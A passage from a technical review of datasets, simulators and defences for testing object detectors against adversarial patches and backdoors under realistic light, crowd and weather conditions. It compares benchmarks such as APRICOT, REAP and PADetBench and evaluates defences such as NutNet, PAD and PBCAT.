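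- The LYNRED set has 4,000 pairs from 12 drives around Grenoble. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset*, recorded the season, the time of day, three levels of occlusion and the air temperature, which ranged from 3.7 to 30 °C. Temperature matters because people stand out less in a thermal image when their surroundings are warm.

Arbez and colleagues also show that results can transfer badly between such datasets. A YOLOv8 model trained on LLVIP's thermal images had an mAP of 0.96 for people on LLVIP's test images and 0.18 on LYNRED's. The change from a fixed camera to one on a moving car probably explains much of the drop.

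BDD100K (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of the weather datasets, with 100,000 dashcam clips from the United States and one annotated frame from each. Its labels cover six weather conditions, three times of day, and whether each object is occluded. Faster R-CNN trained only on daytime images had an AP of 30.6 by day and 23.6 at other times. Training on a random mix of images narrowed the gap, with APs of 29.5 and 26.0. According to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the training and validation sets contain about 110,000 people, or only about 1.4 per image.

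*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) covers bad weather more evenly, with about 1,000 images each of fog, night, rain and snow in Switzerland. It also includes a matching view of every scene, taken on a second drive along the same route in clear daylight. These pairs give a fairly good comparison for buildings and road signs, but not for pedestrians, because different people will be on the street the second time.

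ACDC was designed for labelling pixels rather than drawing boxes. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used it alongside BDD100K, which has few foggy images, but had to compute boxes for traffic signs and lights from ACDC's pixel labels.

### APRICOT, photographs of printed patches

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) released *APRICOT*, which they describe as the first public dataset of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings. The patches make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as a person, a cat or a suitcase, rather than hide one that is. The team designed 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of ten COCO classes and three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), and printed them 10 inches (25 cm) wide on matte card.

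APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of adversarial patches in public places, with one patch in each. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers each took three patches to at least five places and photographed them with their phones, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. Three annotators judged the viewing angle of every patch, and the labels also record its shape and whether it was bent. The lighting varies, but APRICOT doesn't label it, so nobody can calculate its effect from the annotations.

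Braunegg and colleagues counted a success when the detector drew a box with a confidence above 0.3 that overlapped the patch by an IoU of at least 0.1 and was no more than twice its size. When the patches attacked the detector they were made for, success rates were much lower in the photographs than in digital tests:

- Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 50% of digital tests and 17% of photographs. It reported an object of any class in 89% and 43%.
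- For SSD, the rates were 23% and 6% for the intended object, and 70% and 20% for any object.
- For RetinaNet, they were 39% and 3%, and 78% and 29%.

Printing and lighting may not explain the whole drop, because the patches also differed in size. They filled 5% to 25% of the image in the digital tests but typically only about 2% of a photograph. Size also made a large difference among the photographs. SSD reported the intended object in 41% of the 22 photographs where one of its patches filled 10% to 20% of the image, but in only 1% of the 297 where the patch was smaller.

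The success rates for "any object" also lack a control. Detectors often called round patches kites, umbrellas or doughnuts, and square ones televisions or books. A colourful disc with no adversarial pattern might produce some of the same labels.

### Where the two kinds of dataset fail to overlap

Other attack datasets add patches to existing photographs. APDE, from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, uses 94 types of patch on images from COCO and INRIA Person, an older pedestrian dataset. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applies each of ten patches to 2,000 COCO images and 2,000 ImageNet images, which gives 40,000 attacked images. It also adds three kinds of artificial noise to the test images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) provides 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, but they are for face recognition, not for finding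 people in a scene.

The table compares the main datasets with those from the earlier backdoor and lighting studies. "Countable" means a tester can count the annotated people, and "size" means apparent size is the only guide to distance. The table omits REAP and PADetBench, which are mainly for simulating attacks.

| Dataset | Real or rendered | Attack | Light | Occlusion | Density | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
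| CityPersons | Real | None | No | Visible ratio | Countable | Size |
| CrowdHuman | Real | None | No | Visible ratio | Countable | No |
| EuroCity Persons | Real | None | Day or night | Four levels | Countable | Size |
| NightOwls | Real | None | Three levels, all at night | Yes | Countable | Three levels |
| KAIST | Real | None | Day or night | Three levels | Countable | Size, in three bands |
| LLVIP | Real | None | All in the evening | No | Countable | No |
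| BDD100K | Real | None | Time of day, weather | Yes or no | Countable | No |
| ACDC | Real | None | Night, fog, rain, snow | No | Countable | Size |
| LYNRED | Real | None | Time of day, season | Three levels | Countable | Size |
| APRICOT | Real | Patches, phantom objects | No | No | No | Size of patch |
| Bear T-shirt videos | Real | Backdoor, hiding | For each video | No | For each video | Range for each video |
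| DriveByFlyBy | Real | Backdoor, false labels and hiding | Sun or shade | No | No | Overall range |
| AttackScenes | Rendered | Patterned clothing | Three levels | No | No | 18 camera positions |
| APDE | Real photographs, added patches | Patches | No | No | Countable | No |

None of the attack datasets labels occlusion, and none contains real street scenes labelled as night. Only the T-shirt videos record the number of people, but the lighting and distance change along with that number. APRICOT is the only dataset with photographs of printed adversarial patches, but its patches make detectors report objects that aren't there. The datasets in the table therefore include no real photographs of the most studied attack, a printed patch that hides a person from the detector.

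Researchers may have neglected lighting and crowding partly because they expected other conditions to matter more. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested the physical trigger for *Detector Collapse* at distances of 1 to 5 metres and angles from 15° to 165° because they considered distance and angle the most influential conditions.

For some backdoors, a tester could fill part of the gap with existing images. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* looks for possible triggers among the objects in existing image collections. A tester could similarly extend the umbrella check for *CIS-BA* from COCO to the rainy and night images in BDD100K. BDD100K doesn't label umbrellas, so the tester would have to find them by hand.

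### Why INRIA Person and COCO are poor substitutes

INRIA Person and COCO are the main sources of clean images for patch research, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Yan and colleagues still used both to test TriPatch in April 2026, and Qian and colleagues used COCO for their backdoor. Reusing these datasets makes it easier to compare a new attack with older ones, but neither was built to represent busy streets at night.

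INRIA Person dates from 2005. Its test set has 741 images and 566 pedestrians, fewer than one per image on average. Hwang and colleagues include it among datasets that mostly show daytime scenes in fine weather. It has no occlusion labels. Success on these images therefore shows that a patch works mostly in good light and with few other people nearby.

COCO is far more varied. Its images with people show four people on average, and about 15% of those images show ten or more, but pairs of people with heavily overlapping boxes are rare. COCO also has no labels for light or weather, so a tester would have to pick out crowded night streets by hand.

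Thys and colleagues scored attacks against the detector's own output on clean images. This makes the problem worse, because the test excludes anyone the detector misses without a patch. On a dark, crowded street, that would exclude many of the people whose safety is most in doubt.

### Consent, privacy and real crowds

A dataset that filled these gaps would have to show many identifiable people, most of them bystanders. Arbez and colleagues blurred faces and number plates in the LYNRED images to comply with the French data protection authority's rules. Blurring could affect detection, so a tester should compare clean recall on blurred and unblurred images where the law allows it. Shao and colleagues avoided filming by taking pictures from the web, but the people in them had presumably not agreed to appear in a dataset.

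Licences can also restrict access. Braun and colleagues make EuroCity Persons freely available only to academic and non-profit organisations, for non-commercial research. A car manufacturer might therefore need a separate agreement to use the most suitable night images in its own safety tests.

Passers-by also can't provide a good clean baseline, because they won't walk past the camera again in the same arrangement after the wearer changes into a plain shirt. Paid extras can consent to filming and repeat the same walk for each shirt. Hiring twenty of them for several nights on a street closed to traffic would cost far more than adding a patch to COCO photographs.

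## Can rendered images and simulators replace physical tests?

Rendered images and simulators cost far less than paying extras to walk down a closed street, and they make it easier to repeat a test exactly. Cao and colleagues compared a patch on A4 paper, fixed to a pedestrian's chest, with a blank sheet. They kept the same car, camera, pedestrian, road and time window, but warn that nobody can strictly control every condition outdoors. Physical tests also tend to be small. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* used 540 frames to cover 30 patches, five light levels, three distances and a range of angles. If the test included every combination, it had only about one frame for each patch at each light level and distance.

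A simulator can produce thousands of scenes in which only one thing changes, but the scenes are artificial. A compromise is to render a pattern onto real photographs:

| | Physical trial | Pattern rendered onto photographs | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene with and without the pattern | Approximately | Exactly | Exactly |
| One condition varied at a time | Difficult | Rarely possible | Easy |
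| Surroundings | Real | Real | Artificial |
| Light on the pattern | Real | Estimated | Simulated |
| Size of a large test | Thousands of similar video frames | 14,651 road signs | 7,200 scenes per attack |

Rendered images and simulators are useful for comparing attacks and finding weak spots, but there is much less evidence that they can predict how often a real camera system will miss a person.

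### REAP: patches rendered onto real road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, rendered patches onto 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look if somebody had stuck it there. The first part is the geometry:

1. Software traces the sign's outline and takes its convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would form around it. This smooths over annotation errors and places where something covers the edge.
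2. It fits an ellipse or a polygon to the hull and compares the shape with a classifier's label for the sign. A person inspects any mismatch.
3. It picks four reference points, such as the corners of a rectangle or the ends of an ellipse's two axes.
4. It calculates the perspective mapping that moves these points from a flat drawing of the sign to their places in the photograph, and applies the same mapping to the patch. Triangles have only three corners, so they get a simpler mapping.

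The second part is the light. REAP adjusts every pixel of the patch with the formula

P(relit) = α · P + β

where P runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, α sets the contrast and β sets the brightness of black. To estimate them, the software collects all the red, green and blue values on the real sign and sorts them. β is the value at the 20th percentile, and α is the difference between the 80th and the 20th. If these percentiles are 0.55 and 0.15, then β is 0.15 and α is 0.40, so a black pixel of the patch becomes 0.15 and a white one 0.55. On a sign in deep shade the two percentiles lie closer together, and the patch loses contrast along with the sign.

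This works because road signs have standard colours, so the lighting can be estimated from their pixel values. Clothes have no standard colours, and a grey shirt in the sun can have the same pixel values as a white one in the shade, so the formula couldn't separate the colour of the cloth from the lighting. The formula also uses one α and one β for the whole sign and all three colour channels, so it can't reproduce a shadow across half the sign or the tint of a street lamp. The rendering step doesn't account for objects in front of the sign, so the software would draw the patch on top of a branch that should hide it.

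To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They rendered the patch onto each photograph without one and compared the result with the photograph of the printed patch. The full perspective mapping placed the patch's corners most accurately, with an average error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for only moving and resizing the patch. The relighting formula had an error of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 of the 255 brightness levels. Some more complicated methods did almost as well. They compared only how the patches looked, not whether the detector missed the same signs in both versions.

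### How much the rendering changes the result

The attacker in REAP has full access to the detector and computes one patch for each type of sign, using five photographs. The table shows the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. YOLOF is a one-stage detector.

| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| One patch of 25 × 25 cm | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
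| One patch of 25 × 50 cm | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two patches of 25 × 50 cm | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |
| Two patches of 25 × 50 cm, after adversarial training | 13.9% | 57.7% | 3.6% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are less of a threat than people had believed. This is fair for the smallest patch, which added 11 to 18 points. But two large patches added 46 to 54 points, and they note that earlier studies with high success rates used patches of about that size, so their results agree with the older ones better than their conclusion suggests. They also didn't test a blank patch as a control, so it's unclear how many signs the detectors missed simply because something covered them.

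They then compared their rendering with a cruder test of the kind common in earlier work, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a random background and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. For this they used REAP-S, a version of the benchmark with only 11 sign types, and adjusted the detectors' thresholds so that both tests had the same miss rate without a patch. Success here means that the detector found the sign without the patch but not with it. The smallest patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 73% of cases in the crude test and 39% on real photographs. The rates were 89% and 39% for YOLOF, and 57% and 28% for DINO. (The paper's conclusion puts success on undefended models below 28%, but that is the lowest of the three rates.)

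Hingun and colleagues also report that the crude test is a poor guide to which signs are vulnerable. With Faster R-CNN, for example, the attack success rate in the crude test was 85% for large rectangular signs and 51% for medium ones. On real photographs the order was reversed, with 10% for large signs and 34% for medium ones.

Their figures by sign type suggest a closer relationship than they describe. Ranking the 11 types by attack success rate in each test gives a rank correlation of about 0.85 (1 would mean the same order) for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. The main problem seems to be that the crude test is too easy for the attacker. Attacks on YOLOF had a 100% success rate for seven sign types, so the test couldn't distinguish between them, though success rates for those types on real photographs ranged from 25% to 89%.

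Most of the exaggeration comes from the light. The next table shows the detectors' mAP on signs with the smallest patch.

| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Full rendering | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Patch only moved and resized, without perspective | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| No relighting | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Without relighting, the patch keeps its full brightness and contrast even on a dull sign, which makes the attack look 14 to 17 points stronger. Perspective had a much smaller effect. Estimating the light also introduces error. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th would lower mAP by another 5 and 3 points, and the choice between them is based on the 44 pairs.

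REAP's most encouraging result came from adversarial training, in which the detector also trains on signs with freshly computed patches. After this training, the smallest patch raised Faster R-CNN's error rate only from 3.1% to 3.8%, and YOLOF's from 21.0% to 22.5%. Two large patches still made YOLOF fail more than half the time.

After this training, DINO made fewer errors on signs with the smallest patch (1.8%) than on clean signs (9.4%). Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfit to the training patches. Even when they computed a separate patch for every photograph, which no real attacker could do in advance, the attack succeeded only 2.7% of the time. They tentatively conclude that DINO's robustness is real, but say that the result is surprising and needs more research.

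### PADetBench: the same street 7,200 times

REAP uses existing photographs, so a tester can't turn a sunny street into a foggy one. Testers can make that change in PADetBench, by Lian and colleagues, because it runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. Earlier projects had also used CARLA for this purpose. CARLA-GEAR generates test images for many kinds of vision model, and the DCI dataset covers three attacks on three detectors. PADetBench covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors. Lian and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in a journal in November 2025, and its title now specifies texture- and patch-based attacks.

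The simulator renders each attack in 7,200 scenes, which combine three target objects, ten weather settings, two vertical camera angles, eight directions, five distances and three places. It also renders the same scenes with no pattern and with random noise in place of the attack pattern, two controls that physical studies often lack.

Average recall fell by less than 20% for people and by up to 50% for vehicles. Lian and colleagues think the gap is partly because the vehicle patterns wrap around the whole car, while most attacks on person detectors use flat patches. In a further test that supports this explanation, Hu and colleagues' texture lowered CornerNet's recall on people from 87% to 81% when it covered part of the surface, and to 74% when it covered all of it.

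The figure for people is little reassurance about a real attack, because nobody optimised the patterns for the 48 detectors. The patterns are ready-made designs, mostly for older models, and two come from attacks on systems that track people or recognise them across cameras. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how well old patterns transfer. Even the most effective pattern, Hu and colleagues' texture, had a median success rate of only 7% across the detectors.

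The other reason is the choice of metric. These are the results for that texture on four detectors, in per cent:

| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, no pattern | 69.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 | 89.3 |
| Recall, random noise | 68.2 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| Recall, texture | 61.5 | 81.7 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| AP, no pattern | 54.1 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 55.3 |
| AP, random noise | 54.7 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 49.7 |
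| AP, texture | 34.1 | 35.0 | 40.5 | 34.3 |

On YOLOv5, the texture had no effect on recall but lowered AP by 13 points, most likely because recall here includes boxes with very low confidence. Otherwise, it is hard to explain why another detector, RTMDet, had a recall of 98% but an AP of only 53% on people without a pattern. If recall does include these boxes, a pattern that cut a person's score from 0.9 to 0.1 would leave recall unchanged, but a car that ignores boxes scoring below 0.25 would no longer detect that person. YOLOv8 resisted the texture on both measures.

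For vehicles, random noise alone produced most of the drop in AP measured with adversarial camouflage. Faster R-CNN's AP on cars fell from 77 to 38 with random noise and to 14 with ACTIVE, one of the strongest camouflage patterns. An unusual paint job therefore accounts for about 39 of the 63 points lost, and for 14 of the 17 lost on YOLOv8.

### Weather, distance and angle, one at a time

Lian and colleagues also varied one condition at a time, using about 100 images per test. The results are for vehicles, except in one test of distance, which used road signs. The table lists percentage recall on vehicles with no pattern, random noise and ACTIVE, in that order.

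| Condition varied | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 99 / 85 / 56 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Place | 99 / 87 / 74 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Distance | 98 / 89 / 76 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Direction around the car | 100 / 86 / 77 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Vertical camera angle | 85 / 49 / 46 | 100 / 92 / 64 |

Only the test of vertical angles showed that ACTIVE works on YOLOv8. A tester who varied the weather but kept the camera at one height would have concluded that this detector was safe. On Faster R-CNN, the camouflage's advantage over random noise was largest in the weather test (29 points) and smallest in the test of vertical angles (3 points), where random noise alone caused most of the drop in detection.

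These figures are averages over all the settings of a condition, so they don't show whether fog or darkness helps the attacker. *AdvSerial* later used the same simulator to answer that question for the detection of people.

Difficult conditions can change the result dramatically. When Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances, they reproduced earlier published results to within two points. In these easier scenes, ACTIVE lowered YOLOv7's score from 93 to 41. In the full benchmark, it lowered AP only from 91 to 76. They conclude that earlier tests were too easy for attackers, but their results for PVT, a transformer-based detector, point the other way. Its score fell by 38 points in the easier scenes and by 47 in the full set. (The comparison assumes that both sets of scores are AP, which the table of easier scenes doesn't specify.)

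A simulator can also match published figures without matching photographs. As evidence of realism, Lian and colleagues offer a quiz that asks readers to pick out the simulated images from a set in which every image is simulated. The quiz is a good test of whether the images fool people, but it provides little evidence about how a detector would respond to the real scene, because adversarial patterns exploit details that people don't notice.

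### Do simulated and physical results agree?

The closest agreement so far between rendered and physical tests comes from reconstructing a real place. Yuan and Zhang photograph a scene from many positions and use Gaussian splatting to turn the pictures into a 3D model made of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. They attach the patch to a surface in the model, then render it from new positions and distances. This gives a map of the positions from which the attack works, rather than a single success rate.

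The method's overall success rates showed 99.30% agreement with those from photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes, compared with 93.54% for pasting a transformed patch into the image. Pasting also looks accurate overall, but it badly overestimates the attack's success in close views from the side. Because a high average can hide a large error in the conditions that matter, testers need agreement figures for each condition.

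Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with more than 2,400 images per scene. Patches that worked from the position they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range around it. The method assumes flat patches in mostly static scenes, so it suits a road sign or a parked car better than a T-shirt on a walking person.

Digital tests can rank attacks in the wrong order. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compared strips on the ground around a car with a patch on its roof. In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's objectness score by 85.5%, more than the roof patch did. Outdoors, the roof patch was more effective, which the paper attributes to its staying visible. Reducing every digital result by the same percentage would not correct this kind of error, because the ranking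 would stay the same.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that digital patches lost most of their effect after printing. With the printed patches, average confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.88 for YOLOv3 and from 0.98 to 0.93 for Faster R-CNN. The study concludes that digitally made patches don't work in the physical world, at least for the two detectors, two attack methods and five objects it tested. This can't be true of all digital patches, since Xu and colleagues' printed T-shirt hid its wearer in more than half of all frames.

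By contrast, Zhu and colleagues report that the patch they trained on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together stayed effective after printing and in real street scenes. How much effectiveness an attack loses in the physical world seems to depend on the pattern and on how its designers prepared it for printing. The photographs in APRICOT showed large losses too, but the patches were smaller in the image than in the digital tests.

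### Crowds, cloth and backdoors

Neither REAP nor PADetBench tests an attack in a dense crowd. REAP contains only signs. PADetBench includes people but does not vary how many there are, how far apart they are, or how much of the target is covered. It also does not vary the wrinkles in moving cloth or the way a camera adjusts its exposure when the light changes. Neither benchmark includes backdoors.

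Crowds would be the easiest of these to add. PADetBench comes with more than 40 pedestrian models, so a tester could keep the wearer, the light and the camera fixed and add neighbours one at a time. The results would probably be fairly reliable on whether NMS deletes a box, because that depends on the positions and scores of the boxes, and a simulator gets the positions right. They would be less reliable on how often a pattern works in a crowd at night, because that also depends on sensor noise, blur and exposure, which a game engine may reproduce poorly.

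A simulated test for a backdoor is more informative when the attack succeeds than when it fails. If the detector misses a rendered person in the trigger T-shirt but detects the same person in a plain one, the tester has good reason to suspect a backdoor. If it detects both, the detector may be clean, or the rendered shirt may look too different from the one in the photographs used to plant the backdoor.

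## Do defences hold up under realistic conditions?

If a test shows that a detector is vulnerable, its owner can retrain it or add software that checks the incoming images or the model itself. Many such defences work well on digital images, but few have been tested on printed patterns in front of a camera. Defences can also introduce errors. If the software mistakes a boldly patterned shirt for an attack and paints over it, the detector can miss the person wearing it.

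### Finding the patch and painting over it

Most defences against adversarial patches try to locate the patch and cover it before the image reaches the detector. They search in different ways:

- SAC, NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO learn from examples of patches.
- LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi for areas of dense, unpredictable detail. Zmask looks for unusually strong responses inside a neural network.
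- NutNet and DIFFender use generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like, and treat whatever doesn't fit as a patch.
- PAD needs no examples. It looks for a region that differs from its surroundings in both content and image structure, and outlines it with SAM, a general-purpose model for separating objects.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested all nine, plus two certified defences, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They computed 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, then pasted each patch into 1,000 images from INRIA Person and COCO to create the 94,000-image APDE dataset. In the main comparison, every person wears a patch made for the detector under attack. This is a hard test for the defences because patches transfer poorly to other detectors.

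The table shows AP for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. The last column gives the lowest AP for any patch and detector in that comparison.

| | Clean images | With patches | With patches, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.7 | 30.7 | not given |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
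| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform about equally well, but PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car. NutNet is fast but loses 3.3 points on clean images, and the loss varies between detectors. With YOLOv7, NutNet lowered clean AP from 95.6 to 87.2. Even on images with patches, YOLOv7 did slightly worse with NutNet (63.7) than without it (65.1).

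NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, left the attacker with the lowest success rate. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disrupt the attack, as it was in the masking tests for *DePatch*.

Defences had more trouble finding patches that look like dogs. Against one of these, the best of six defences raised AP by 10 points, while the best defence against a conventional patch raised it by 43. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the dog patches' unfamiliar overall statistics rather than to a lack of fine detail, the usual explanation. But the dog patches also do less damage. With NutNet running, AP was 80.5 against that dog patch and 68.0 against the conventional one.

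A defence trained on a narrow set of patches can fail almost completely on a new one. Against one rectangular patch, which the main comparison apparently leaves out, SAC's AP was 4.2. Retraining SAC on APDE raised it to 71.3, even though the training images didn't include that patch. Across three retrained defences and seven attacks, the average gain was 15 points. But retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT lowered its AP on the same rectangular patch from 52 to 44, perhaps because APRICOT is small and its patches make detectors report objects that aren't there.

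### Why PAD erased people

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues used an iPhone 16 Pro to photograph 30 patches at five light levels, at 3, 6 and 9 metres, and at angles from −90° to 90°. The attack weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera, with AP 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. More light weakened the attack and helped the defences.

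Dim light therefore seems to both strengthen the patch and weaken the defence. But the results include AP only with a patch in view, so these effects can't be distinguished from people being harder to detect in dim light.

Defences that did well on digital images generally did well here too, except for PAD, which many others overtook. Its masks showed that it still found and removed the patches, but it also mistook people for patches and erased them.

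PAD's design may explain this. A pasted patch was not photographed with the rest of the scene, so its sharpness and noise differ from those of its surroundings. A printed patch shares the scene's light, blur and sensor noise, so it stands out less. A person in front of a wall also differs from the surroundings in content, and SAM is good at outlining whole objects. This explanation is an inference, but comparing pasted and printed patches in the same scenes could test it.

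The digital tests showed little sign of the problem, because PAD lost only 1.3 points on clean images. PAD also had a perfect result against a patch that makes detectors report a phantom person, but Zheng and colleagues ran that test on images without people, so it couldn't have revealed whether PAD erases people.

Ordinary clothing and crowds could cause similar errors. LGS and Jedi look for abrupt edges and dense detail, which checked shirts and packed pavements also have. Both defences already lower AP by 5 to 6 points on clean images, and the drop may well be larger in a real crowd, because few people in those images overlap heavily. A single AP score for clean images also doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on people in patterned clothes.

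### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows which defence is running can design a patch to fool both the defence and the detector. Zheng and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks and found that SAC failed easily. A smoother patch was enough to defeat LGS, which detects abrupt changes. Jedi and Zmask detect properties that patches seem to need, so a patch that avoided them was less effective against the detector.

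PAD held up well, but this is weak evidence that it is secure. Attackers normally calculate how each pixel affects the defence, which they can't do through PAD, so Zheng and colleagues could only make the patch blend in with its surroundings. An attacker might do better by using a substitute model, or by trying many patches and keeping the best.

*PBCAT*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, reports much worse results for defences that filter the image or the detector's internal features. It tested ten of them on Faster R-CNN with adaptive attacks. Against a patch made with Thys and colleagues' method, AP ranged from 19 to 64, compared with 37 without a defence. Against rendered clothing with Hu and colleagues' texture, AP was no higher than 6 with any of the defences. Painting over a pattern that covers most of the body also removes most of the person.

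### Training on patches and faint noise

Adversarial training teaches the detector to withstand adversarial patterns, so there is no separate patch finder to fool. Hingun and colleagues found that it worked well on road signs. It is harder to use for detecting people because attackers can cover a whole outfit with a pattern, and training on large, strong patches can hide so much of each object that the detector fails to learn.

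PBCAT gets around this by combining small, strong changes with faint ones. During training, the software does the following:

1. For about half the objects in each image, it places a square at a random position near the object's centre and divides it into 64 smaller squares.
2. It calculates how strongly each small square affects the detector's error, and keeps the 32 with the largest effect.
3. It changes the pixels in those squares, by up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels, in the direction that increases the error. It also changes every pixel in the image by up to 4 levels, which is barely visible.
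4. It adjusts the detector's weights to find the objects anyway. The same calculation serves this step and the previous one, so training takes about as long as usual.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

where x is an image, y its correct boxes, f the detector, L its error and δ the combined change. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, and the outer minimum is the detector's response.

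The results below are Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people. The camouflage is a second clothing attack, designed to look like ordinary army patterns. Neither clothing pattern was used in training the detector.

| | No defence | Faint noise only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA Person, clean | 96.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| INRIA Person, patch of Thys and colleagues | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Rendered people, clean | 86.4 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
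| Rendered people, texture of Hu and colleagues | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Rendered people, camouflage | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

Against Hu and colleagues' texture, PBCAT achieved twice the AP of training with faint noise alone. It needed both the noise and the patches, since training with patches alone gave an AP of only 1.6. Picking half of the small squares at random, rather than by PBCAT's method, greatly reduced AP against the texture, to 14.2.

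Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on INRIA Person. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss in general, although clean AP rose by 6 points on the rendered people. INRIA Person is a poor test of this loss because nearly all its people are easy to detect. A detector that has learned to rely less on fine detail might lose more accuracy on distant or half-hidden pedestrians at night.

Robustness also depended on the detector. FCOS scored 55.1 against the texture and 26.0 against the camouflage, while the transformer DN-DETR scored 16.8 and 56.8. Because the two detectors ranked in opposite order on the two patterns, a buyer who tested only one pattern could easily choose the wrong detector.

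The physical evidence is four videos of people in adversarial clothing, indoors and outdoors. The trained detector found the wearers in most frames, but there is no exact detection rate. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing and lighting weaken the attack. PAD is a counterexample because a real camera can weaken the defence too. The risk is probably smaller for PBCAT, which never erases part of the image, but its performance in dim light and crowds still needs to be measured.

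### What ObjectSeeker guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that, under certain conditions, no pattern can hide an object. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence from 2023, draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. If a mask covers an entire adversarial patch, the patch can't influence that result. ObjectSeeker then adds any newly found objects to the original detections.

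The proof covers a person only if the detector still finds them in a masked image that hides the whole patch. If the patch is on the chest, the masks leave only the head and shoulders, the legs, or a strip down one side visible. If a parked car already hides the legs, even less is left to detect. An outfit covered in an adversarial texture defeats the method, because a mask that hides the whole pattern also hides nearly all of the wearer.

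The defender also has to set limits on the number and size of the patches in advance. A guarantee for one patch would not cover two people wearing patches in a crowd, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of patches. Even one patch requires a lot of computation. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines, and if that means 30 in each direction, the detector has to run about 120 extra times per image.

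In a test with one patch on YOLOv3, AP was 32.2 with no defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. The patch wasn't designed to defeat either defence, so the test doesn't show ObjectSeeker's main advantage, which is that a valid certificate holds whatever the attacker does, whereas an adaptive attack can weaken NutNet. A safety decision would need the number of people the certificate covers, which AP doesn't measure.

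### Patches in noisy images

The sensor noise in low-light images could disrupt the patch, the detector or the defence. *The Unseen Adversaries*, from April 2026, combined patches with artificial noise and tested five detectors on COCO:

| mAP | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 33.6 | 20.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 15.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 34.7 |
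| YOLOv10 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.7 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

The paper concludes that noise makes patches more effective. The table can't support this for detectors because it has no column for noise without a patch, and noise alone might account for the entire further drop of 13 to 18 points. The patches were designed to fool image classifiers, which explains why they had so little effect without noise.

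The same study trained software to recognise images that contain a patch. It was about 99% accurate on the patch it had trained on. On nine unfamiliar patches, the best version was about 80% accurate on COCO, and about 74% accurate when the images were noisy. If the errors fell equally on clean and attacked images, it would raise a false alarm on about one clean image in five, or one in four with noise.

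### Scanning a model for a backdoor

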